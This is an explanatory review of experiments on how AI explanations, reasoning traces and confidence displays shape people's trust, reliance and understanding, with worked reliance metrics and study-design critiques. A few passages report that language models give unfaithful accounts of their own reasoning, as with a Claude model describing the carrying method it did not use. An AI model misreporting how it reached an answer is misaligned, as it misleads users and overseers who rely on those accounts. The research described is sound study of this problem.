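# How explanations of AI answers affect people's trust and performance: the experimental evidence

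## How people are tested with an AI assistant that explains itself

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often accompany an answer with reasons or the steps that came before it, and some interfaces attach a confidence score. Researchers study how these additions affect readers, mostly through controlled experiments. In these experiments, researchers give people questions and an assistant, vary what the assistant displays, and compare how much people trust it and how often they answer correctly.

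### What a language model produces

The assistants in the recent experiments run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations with adjustable settings called parameters. Developers design a training process that automatically adjusts the parameters until the network predicts text well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a network has learned, and in almost all cases they do not.

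A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "uncertainty" might become "un", "certain" and "ty". At each step, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called its activations.

Users can't tell directly from a model's token probabilities, activations or fluency whether an answer is right. A token's probability measures how well it continues the text, and a popular misconception can continue a text very well. Probability also splits between wordings, so "yes" and "certainly" may each get a middling probability although they give the same answer. Activations contain information about how the model produced the answer, but they are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what a given pattern represents. Fluent answers can also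 be made up. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the basic reason models make up answers is that training pushes them to always guess a next word.

### Two things called "explanation"

In the broad sense, an explanation is anything shown with an AI answer to help a person understand or judge it. This includes both justifications, which argue that the answer is correct, and accounts of what in the network led the model to give it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studies the supporting details that chatbots give by default, and states that these describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it.

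Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the model's answer. For example, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model computes a rough total, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asks the model how it got the answer, it replies with the school method of carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so it justifies the answer, but it isn't how the model computed it.

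Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definition of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They also argue that readers cannot judge faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one.

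They warn that an experiment on users can show that a display is useful, but finding out whether it is faithful takes a test on the model itself. Suppose a display highlights the words that supposedly mattered to the model, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this display because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model.

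### Four kinds of display, one question

These experiments use questions like this invented one: "Can you catch shingles from someone who has it?" The correct answer is no, because shingles comes from chickenpox virus that has lain dormant in the patient's own body. Someone without immunity who touches the blisters can catch chickenpox, but not shingles. In this example, the assistant answers "Yes".

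| Kind of display | What might appear with the answer "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Written reasons | "Shingles blisters contain live virus, and contact with the fluid can pass it to another person." |
| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs of working that name the virus, note that it spreads by touch, bring up the difference between chickenpox and shingles, and then drop it |
| Uncertainty display | A bar marked "70% confident", the words "I'm not sure, but", or a red tint behind "Yes" |
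| Internal-state display | A small chart computed from the activations, with a label such as "guessing: high" |

This wrong answer is hard to catch because the written reason is true. A reader would have to notice that the reason supports a slightly different claim.

Reasoning traces became common with reasoning systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as models that use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before a final answer. A trace is text from the same model, and it too can be unfaithful, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer.

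Uncertainty figures come from different sources. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) calculated a score for each word from the token probabilities, but for the whole answer they prompted the model to state a percentage. A display of the model's internal state draws more directly on its computation, but someone still has to interpret the numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about tools that turn activations into sentences. For example, a tool might report that the model chose to break bad news gently, which sounds believable but may not be what happened inside the model.

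### One trial from start to finish

Villavicencio and colleagues ran their experiment on difficult medical questions that called for yes-or-no style decisions. The shingles question can stand in for one of them. Participants were adults recruited online who had a degree and some experience with chatbots but no medical job. After a background questionnaire, a tutorial and a few comprehension questions, they saw the first question on the screen with the assistant's answer. Some versions of the assistant also showed uncertainty, using a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or tinted words. Otherwise, participants saw no uncertainty information.

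The participant can then check the answer by opening its links or using a search panel built into the page, and the software logs every click. Some people skip this step. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying less on the AI used the underlying evidence more. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

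Then the participant submits a final answer, rates confidence in the assistant's response and in their own answer on separate five-point scales, and ticks the sources that informed the decision. Someone who submits "yes" to the shingles question has accepted a wrong AI answer, which researchers count as overreliance. After seven more questions, the participant fills out a questionnaire about their trust in the system and how transparent it seemed. The session takes about 24 minutes.

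### What the designs can and cannot settle

Researchers randomly assign each participant to one version of the assistant, called a condition. This spreads careful people, AI enthusiasts and fast clickers across the conditions, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the display. The same inference can't be made about things participants choose for themselves, such as whether to click on a source link. Kim and colleagues found more correct answers when people had clicked on one, but the people who click may be more careful to begin with.

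In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one condition. Villavicencio and colleagues used this design, with 48 people in each of four groups. Kim and colleagues used a within-subjects design, where everyone sees every condition. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with written reasons and whether it came with source links. Each of their 308 participants saw all eight combinations once, in random order. This design needs fewer people because everyone serves as their own comparison, but people may judge an answer by contrast with earlier ones. After a few answers with reasons, a bare "yes" may look more suspicious than it would to someone who had seen only bare answers. Twenty-eight participants did write that they had gone against the assistant when it gave no explanation.

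In both experiments, the researchers made the assistant wrong half the time so that they would have enough wrong answers to study how people handle them. Kim and colleagues also picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had got right. Without seeing reasons or sources, participants agreed with 78% of the assistant's wrong answers and only 67% of its right ones, presumably because the wrong answers sounded more likely. Absolute rates like these are a poor guide to everyday use, so the differences between conditions are more informative.

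Preregistration means that researchers file their design and analysis plan before they collect data. This guards against building a paper around a result that arose by chance. The experiment by Kim and colleagues varied three features and measured eight outcomes, so some comparison would probably look impressive by luck alone. Their plan also set the rules for excluding participants in advance, and these rules removed 12 of 320 people.

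Most experiments use answers prepared in advance. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT live. Its first response was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and it sometimes changed its answer partway through a conversation, so each participant faced a slightly different assistant. For the main experiment, they invented an assistant called "Theta" with fixed answers. They got its wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong option was correct. Participants could type a follow-up question but never saw a reply. Prepared answers also become dated. Theta's answers are from the summer of 2024, and Villavicencio and colleagues, publishing in 2026, used GPT-4o mini, a model from the same summer.

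Both of these experiments paid participants for their time, not their accuracy, so participants lost no money by agreeing with every AI answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online participants. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and 8 did not describe payment. Some bonus schemes include a penalty, such as 5 cents for a correct decision and a loss of 2 cents for a wrong one. Only 12 of the papers discussed whether incentives had affected their results, and the few that tested this had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust.

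In a more recent test, paying people for accuracy appeared to have only a small effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked answers could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. Among those without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference well within chance. The bonus did not help those with AI assistance either. Unassisted raters did score higher with the bonus on the cases that the model had got wrong, so it may make people somewhat more careful on those cases.

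Bonuses usually reward a correct final answer, however the participant reached it. If the assistant is right more often than the participant, copying it is the sensible way to earn bonuses. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) starts from this problem and tests other schemes, including one that pays an extra £0.06 on items where the AI's confidence is below one half and nothing extra on the rest.

### When people answer first

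Nearly all of these experiments use the judge-advisor set-up, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and makes the final decision. Psychologists used it to study advice between people long before chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020.

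In the trial above, the participant saw the assistant's answer straight away. A participant who submits "yes" on shingles may therefore have followed the assistant or may have believed it all along, a problem that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. Asking for an answer beforehand solves this, because anyone who moves from "no" to "yes" after the advice has visibly been swayed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and then decide and rate their confidence again. They also have to pick out the features that the AI highlighted, to show that they read the advice.

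But asking people for a first answer also changes their behaviour. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of dogs with an AI tool that flagged possible findings. Eleven saw the flags from the start, and eight had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the flags from the start marked it as present in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The group that answered first rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the flags. They revised 70 of 10,560, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. On findings where experts usually agree, this group was more accurate than the other when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

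The study had only nineteen participants and used a looser threshold for significance than usual. Of the earlier experiments with lay people that Fogliato and colleagues review, one found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had first given their own answer, and another found no difference between the two orders. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which calls the two orders "AI-first" and "human-first", summarises the literature as showing less overreliance when people go first, but says that experts then tend to neglect advice that is better than their own judgement. Reliance rates from the two orders should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

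Neither order closely resembles an ordinary chat. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people refine a request to a language model over many turns, so there may be no separate first answer to record and no single piece of advice to accept or reject. For example, someone worried about shingles might start by describing a rash and a vague guess about it, and the assistant's replies might already have shaped their question by the time they ask whether it is contagious.

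## Trust and reliance: the difference and how each is measured

Researchers distinguish between what people think of an assistant and what they do with its answers. Studies of AI still use the definitions in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic systems. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose out. Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it directly. Someone who submits the assistant's "yes" on shingles has relied on it, whatever they think of it.

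### How trust and reliance come apart

In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes their intention to use it, which they act on if circumstances allow. What they do also depends on other things, including how busy they are and how confident they are in their own ability. For example, someone may trust the assistant in general but still answer "no" on shingles because a doctor recently explained the disease to them. Someone else may have little trust in it but submit "yes" because they have no better idea.

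The eight computer science graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. They thought aloud while comparing pairs of explanations of electrical engineering concepts, one from a human and one from an AI. Some explanations were wrong, and the researchers sometimes swapped the source labels. The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more competent than AI, but avoided asking them for help because they feared being judged. They expected AI to make mistakes and used it anyway, because it was available at two in the morning and, as one student said, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me."

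Eight students are too few to show how common this pattern is. The researchers asked the students about their reliance rather than observing it. They also studied a different kind of reliance, asking where students go for help, whereas most experiments measure whether people adopt a particular answer. But the interviews suggest one reason why making an AI more or less trustworthy might not change how much people use it.

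In a larger experiment, trust and reliance were only moderately related. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each checked eight claims with an AI fact-checker. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and at the end they filled out a trust questionnaire. People with higher trust scores followed the AI more often (a correlation of 0.425), but trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Even this result is doubtful, because the paper also reports a negative correlation in each of its three groups, between −0.17 and −0.35. The groups did not differ detectably in trust or reliance, so it is hard to see how three negative correlations could combine into a positive one.

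### Questionnaires and ratings

One of the most popular trust questionnaires comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 2000). People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". The other five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", so researchers reverse the scores on these five before combining all 12.

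The total mixes several things. Someone who considers an assistant honest but often mistaken would score higher on some statements and lower on others. One statement is "I am familiar with the system", although people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert assessment of the questionnaire, finds that it meets 6 of 13 criteria for a well-developed scale. The original paper does not define trust or report whether the scores are consistent or predict anything. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the questionnaire is skewed toward positive ratings. This skew makes a high score hard to interpret on its own, but it matters less when researchers compare two groups who filled out the same questionnaire.

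Robert Hoffman and colleagues later wrote a trust scale for AI systems that give explanations. Its statements cover whether the system seems predictable, reliable and efficient, among other things. These qualities are more relevant to a question-answering assistant than whether it "provides security", another statement in the older scale. But they still concern the system as a whole, so a participant can agree that an assistant is reliable without knowing which of its eight answers to reject.

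Many researchers use shorter sets of statements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.89). The statements therefore probably have something in common, but their consistency doesn't show that what they share affects what people do.

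The quickest way to measure trust is a single rating after each answer, like the five-point confidence rating in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. It lets researchers compare people's trust in correct answers with their trust in wrong ones, which a questionnaire at the end of the session cannot do. But a single rating is noisier than an average of several, and rating every answer may make people more sceptical.

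None of these scores shows by itself whether people trust an assistant too much. Lee and See use "calibration" for how well trust matches what a system can do, and "resolution" for how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and a user thinks each of its answers has a 70% chance of being right. This user's trust is well calibrated on average but has no resolution, because it is the same for correct and wrong answers. To check calibration, researchers need to measure trust as a probability, and a 5 on a seven-point scale doesn't translate into one.

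Researchers can ask people for the percentage chance that the AI's answer is correct, or they can infer it from bets. For example, a participant might choose between a certain 70p and a gamble that pays £1 if the answer is correct. Someone who gambles presumably thinks the answer has at least a 70% chance of being right, and has a financial reason to choose honestly. But cautious people may take the 70p even when they are fairly sure the AI is right, so bets measure attitude to risk as well as trust.

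### Accepting correct and wrong answers

Most measures of reliance depend on the share of the AI's answers that are correct (*p*), the share of correct answers that people accept (*a*), and the share of wrong answers that people accept (*b*). The table applies the measures to an invented experiment with 100 correct and 100 wrong AI answers to yes-or-no questions. People accept 60 of the correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones without an explanation, and 75 of the correct answers and 65 of the wrong ones with an explanation.

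| Measure | Formula | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: share of all AI answers that people accept | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* | 55% | 70% |
| Overreliance: share of wrong AI answers that people accept | *b* | 50% | 65% |
| Underreliance: share of correct AI answers that people reject | 1 − *a* | 40% | 25% |
| Discrimination: how much more often people accept correct answers than wrong ones | *a* − *b* | 10 points | 10 points |
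| Judgment accuracy: share of AI answers that people rightly accept or rightly reject | *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) | 55% | 55% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | (1 − *p*)*b* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] | 45% | 46% |

Researchers could describe this result in very different ways. Agreement rose by 15 points, so the explanation made people rely more on the AI. Overreliance rose by 15 points, and underreliance fell by 15 points. But people were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and they made just as many mistakes as before.

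Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say that people must do this to improve on the AI's performance alone, and that experiments have often found that they can't. Researchers who report appropriate reliance as a single percentage usually mean the measure listed in the table as judgment accuracy.

Final accuracy is the share of people's final answers that are correct. On yes-or-no questions, it equals judgment accuracy, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with a correct "no". With more options, final accuracy can be lower, since a person may reject one wrong answer and choose another. Some experiments have no final answer to score. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, for example, participants who rejected the AI's verdict said only that the claim needed more research.

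Discrimination varies a lot between experiments. The fact-checking participants, who could open the evidence behind each verdict, accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, a difference of about 38 points. Discrimination was negative in the experiment by Kim and colleagues when people saw neither reasons nor sources. They accepted 67% of correct answers and 78% of wrong ones, a difference of −11 points, and would have done better if they had reversed every decision.

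### Why the AI's accuracy changes the verdict

Now suppose that the AI in the invented experiment is right 95% of the time, and people accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Out of 2,000 answers, 1,900 are correct and 100 are wrong. Without an explanation, people rightly accept 1,140 answers and rightly reject 50, so judgment accuracy is 59.5%. With an explanation, they rightly accept 1,425 and rightly reject 35, so accuracy is 73%. The explanation made no difference to accuracy in the earlier case, but here it improves accuracy by 13.5 points.

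This happens because an explanation's effect on judgment accuracy is

*p* × (increase in *a*) − (1 − *p*) × (increase in *b*).

When half the answers are wrong, accepting an extra percentage point of the wrong answers lowers people's accuracy as much as accepting an extra percentage point of the correct ones raises it. When 95% are correct, there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so anything that makes people accept more answers of both kinds will raise their accuracy.

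An explanation can raise judgment accuracy even if it makes people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose it raises acceptance of correct answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 15. Judgment accuracy would fall by 5 points in an experiment where half the AI's answers are wrong, but rise by 4 points if the AI were right 95% of the time. It would not change if the AI were right 75% of the time.

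Experiments that make half the AI's answers wrong therefore mostly test whether a display helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones. In everyday use, the AI is usually right much more often than that, so a display can improve people's final answers just by persuading them to accept the AI's. People could get the same benefit without an explanation by accepting every answer. In the example, they would then be right 95% of the time, compared with 73% for the people who saw explanations.

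This calculation could change in practice because people would probably accept answers at different rates once they found out that the AI is nearly always right. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but accepting wrong advice about a drug dose may be much worse than ignoring correct advice. In the example, the explanation leads people to accept 285 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanation does more harm than good.

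*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case like the example. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But the researchers found no evidence that the explanations' effect on acceptance depended on whether the AI was right, so they warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

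### Measures for people who answer first

When participants answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice, researchers can calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the AI's estimate divided by the gap between that estimate and the person's first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

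But neither of these takes into account whether the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do:

- **Switching to correct advice** (they call it relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Resisting wrong advice** (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

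Someone who first says "no" on shingles, sees the AI's "yes" and stays with "no" improves the second ratio. Someone who first says "yes" doesn't count toward either ratio, because their first answer matched the AI's.

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios with 200 participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the verdict of a simple text classifier. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier. The classifier generally judged 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

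Participants who saw the highlighted words switched to correct advice in 39% of cases, compared with 30% for the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They resisted wrong advice in 69% of cases, compared with 72%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people rely on advice whether or not it was correct. This is plausible, but people got about 55% of the reviews right on their own, so each percentage is based on only about four reviews per participant. The study could easily have missed a real drop of a few points in resistance to wrong advice.

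Although people's behaviour had changed, their average score on the trust questionnaire was almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them.

Reporting only one of the ratios can be misleading because it can hide a benefit or a drawback of an explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the AI's advice. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects was very uncertain, with estimates for switching to correct advice ranging from 0.3% to 32.9%.

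### Records of what people check

The measures described so far don't distinguish between accepting an answer after checking it and accepting it blindly. Some experiments therefore record whether people open the sources. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents behind clickable boxes next to each claim. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only 3 of 208 never opened any. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who accept a lot and check very little may be relying too much on the AI, even when the usual measures show no problem. Someone who accepts every answer without checking will score well on those measures as long as the AI is right.

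Researchers can also look for signs of checking in ordinary conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, mostly from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer.

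The remaining 71.3% count as "accepting", which means only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. The records don't show whether anyone clicked a link or looked something up elsewhere, and they leave out people who stopped replying. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is checking the answer with the same system that produced it. Biswas and Lin point out that the labels describe visible acts, not what people privately trust.

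Conversations also produce text that people can accept in part. Someone might keep an assistant's outline for a letter, rewrite half the sentences and delete a claim they don't believe. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the assistant's wording remains in the final version. Researchers would still have to judge whether people were right to use what they kept.

### How studies choose among the measures

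*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025 that measured appropriate reliance, and found no agreed way to measure it. Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments, followed by overreliance in 13. Ten experiments reported switching to correct advice and nine reported resisting wrong advice. Underreliance, agreement and the switch fraction each appeared in eight.

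Five of the 13 experiments that reported overreliance did not report underreliance. This is a problem because a display that makes people reject more AI answers, right or wrong, will reduce overreliance even if people are ignoring correct answers. The wider literature probably reports both measures even less often, since the review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

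The trust measures vary just as much. Five of the experiments used a measure called "Trust in Automation" and four used a subjective trust rating. The shared name is confusing because it does not refer to the 12 statements by Jian and colleagues. For example, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used two subscales of another questionnaire, which measure people's general tendency to trust and their trust in the system.

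Researchers also use terms for reliance inconsistently. Raees and Papangelis show that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice would count as "appropriate reliance" in one tradition, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third. Schemmer and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" more strictly, using it only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. By that standard, people who reach 73% accuracy with help from an AI that is right 95% of the time are not relying on it appropriately, however much the explanation helped them.

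Researchers calculate overreliance in at least three ways. Suppose a participant answers 20 yes-or-no questions and then sees the AI's answers, 10 correct and 10 wrong. On the questions the AI gets wrong, her first answer is right in six cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in three of those. In the other four cases, her first answer matches the AI's wrong answer, and she keeps it. On the questions the AI gets right, she disagrees with it at first in four cases.

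She ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 7 of 10 cases, so her overreliance is 70% by the formula in the table above. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases she would have got right by herself. She ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 3 of those 6, which gives 50%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 3 cases by all 10 of her initial disagreements with the AI, which gives 30%.

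## Understanding: questionnaires, interviews and tests

Measures of reliance record what people did with an answer, but not whether they understood the assistant. Someone might reject the "yes" on shingles because they spotted the flaw in the written reason, or because they dislike chatbots. Researchers also measure understanding, but they use the word to mean several different things.

| What the person has | How researchers measure it | Example with the shingles assistant |
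|---|---|---|
| A feeling of understanding | Ratings of statements such as "I understand how the AI reached this answer" | The user gives a 4 out of 5 |
| The ability to predict the AI | Forecasts of its answers to new questions | The user correctly expects another "yes" to a similar question |
| The ability to spot its errors | Decisions in cases where it is wrong | The user notices that the reason supports a different claim |
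| Knowledge of what drove the answer | A comparison between the user's account and tests on the model | The user suspects that the model repeated a popular misconception, and tests confirm it |

People can have one of these without the others. For example, a user who has noticed that an assistant answers "yes" to every question about catching a disease could predict those answers perfectly without knowing why it gives them.

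### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In a typical test, participants study some inputs along with the model's outputs and explanations. They then predict the model's output on new inputs, and score a point for matching it even when the model is wrong. If they do better than people who saw no explanations, the explanations helped. In the counterfactual version, participants see one input with the model's output and predict what the model would do if part of that input were different.

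Hase and Bansal ran both versions of the test with text and tabular classifiers, and compared five kinds of explanation. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature of a case influenced the output, helped people predict the tabular classifier's output. A method that compares a case with typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

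Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily help people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants used models that gave the same outputs but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see their workings. People were better at predicting a model with few features and visible workings. But they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them, and people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that seeing the workings gave people too much information to take in.

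Simulatability is also only a partial test of faithfulness. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated test of explanations of language models, is based on the idea that a fully faithful and complete explanation would let people predict a model accurately. But an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model works. If a model is usually right, a short lesson on shingles will help people predict its answers about shingles, even if the author of the lesson knows nothing about the model. The test therefore uses new questions that differ systematically from the earlier ones, which makes it harder to succeed by guessing from similar cases. Newer experiments also test prediction, by asking people to forecast a chatbot's traits from a display of its internal state.

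### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

People who have to predict an AI's answers have a reason to study its explanations, but people making their own decisions can ignore the explanations and just accept or reject its advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference matters.

In one experiment, people saw 24 photos of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers with four photos of plates it classed as similar, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its example photos showed the error.

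In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a stand-in for real use. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations of both kinds.

| | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
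|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. Of those who predicted the AI's answers, 62% would have preferred the version with photos. Of those who made their own decisions, 63% preferred the version with ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. But this second group was better at catching the AI's mistakes with photos, with a discrimination score of 41 points, compared with 29 points with ingredients.

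Participants' ratings of how well they understood the recommendations didn't show this difference either. The ratings were equal for both kinds of explanation, and slightly higher with explanations than without (3.84 against 3.67 out of 5). Explanations improved participants' decisions overall. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with explanations, which was about the AI's own accuracy.

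The proxy task was informative in one way, because the people who did it preferred the photos, which turned out to be better for catching errors. But their predictions were equally accurate with both explanations, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed a 15-point difference. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the pay and whether people knew the true fat content. Chance is a less likely reason for the reversal, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

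The researchers think the reason is mental effort. People who predicted the AI's answers had to work through the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. People who made their own decisions could skip that work and accept the recommendation, and they may have taken a more complicated explanation as a sign of competence. This is plausible, but the researchers measured mental demand only for the people who predicted the AI's answers.

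### Rating a model's reasoning

A text that helps to train a model can be hard for people to follow. Developers often train small models to imitate the reasoning traces of larger ones, such as DeepSeek's R1. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared R1's traces with three alternatives: summaries of the traces, explanations of R1's answers (both written by another model), and relevant facts that a simple program picked out from the passage in the question.

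The researchers trained four small models on each kind of text, using questions about events that overlap in time. For three of the four models, training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy. The program's texts were correct but were among the worst to train on.

But people rated R1's traces lower than the program's texts. The researchers gave 100 people five questions each, with answers and one kind of text. R1's traces scored about 3.4 out of 5 for how predictable, easy to follow and consistent with the facts the reasoning was, while the program's texts scored between 4.6 and 4.9. People also found R1's traces about twice as mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31).

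One of the statements was that the reasoning helped people understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's texts scored 4.86 on this, although they were not a record of any model's reasoning. People apparently felt they understood the model because the text gave a clear argument for the answer. The two statements that the researchers label "faithfulness" also cannot show whether a text matches what produced the answer, since they concern gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the facts in the passage.

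The low ratings show that people found R1's traces hard to read. Nobody had to use the traces to predict the model's behavior or catch a mistake, so the ratings don't measure whether people could have.

### Asking a model about its decisions

A conversation might help people understand a model better than a fixed display, because they can ask about whatever puzzles them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means "explainable AI"), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this at Delft University of Technology. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a classifier's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten.

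One group saw only the prediction. A second could also explore a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the features that mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third got the same explanations through a chat with fixed options. A fourth used a version of this chat that steered people toward the features they had considered important. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4-based assistant.

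| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Chat with fixed options | Chat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switching to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Resisting wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

All the explanations made people much worse at resisting wrong advice, and the steering chat gave similar results to the ordinary chat. Participants spent an average of 22 minutes on the study if they saw only predictions, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with GPT-4, but the differences in final accuracy could have been due to chance.

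According to the paper's abstract, the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the statistical tests don't support this. The researchers found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the system. On trust, people with explanations considered the classifier more understandable and predictable than people without them did, but there was no significant difference between the chat and the dashboard.

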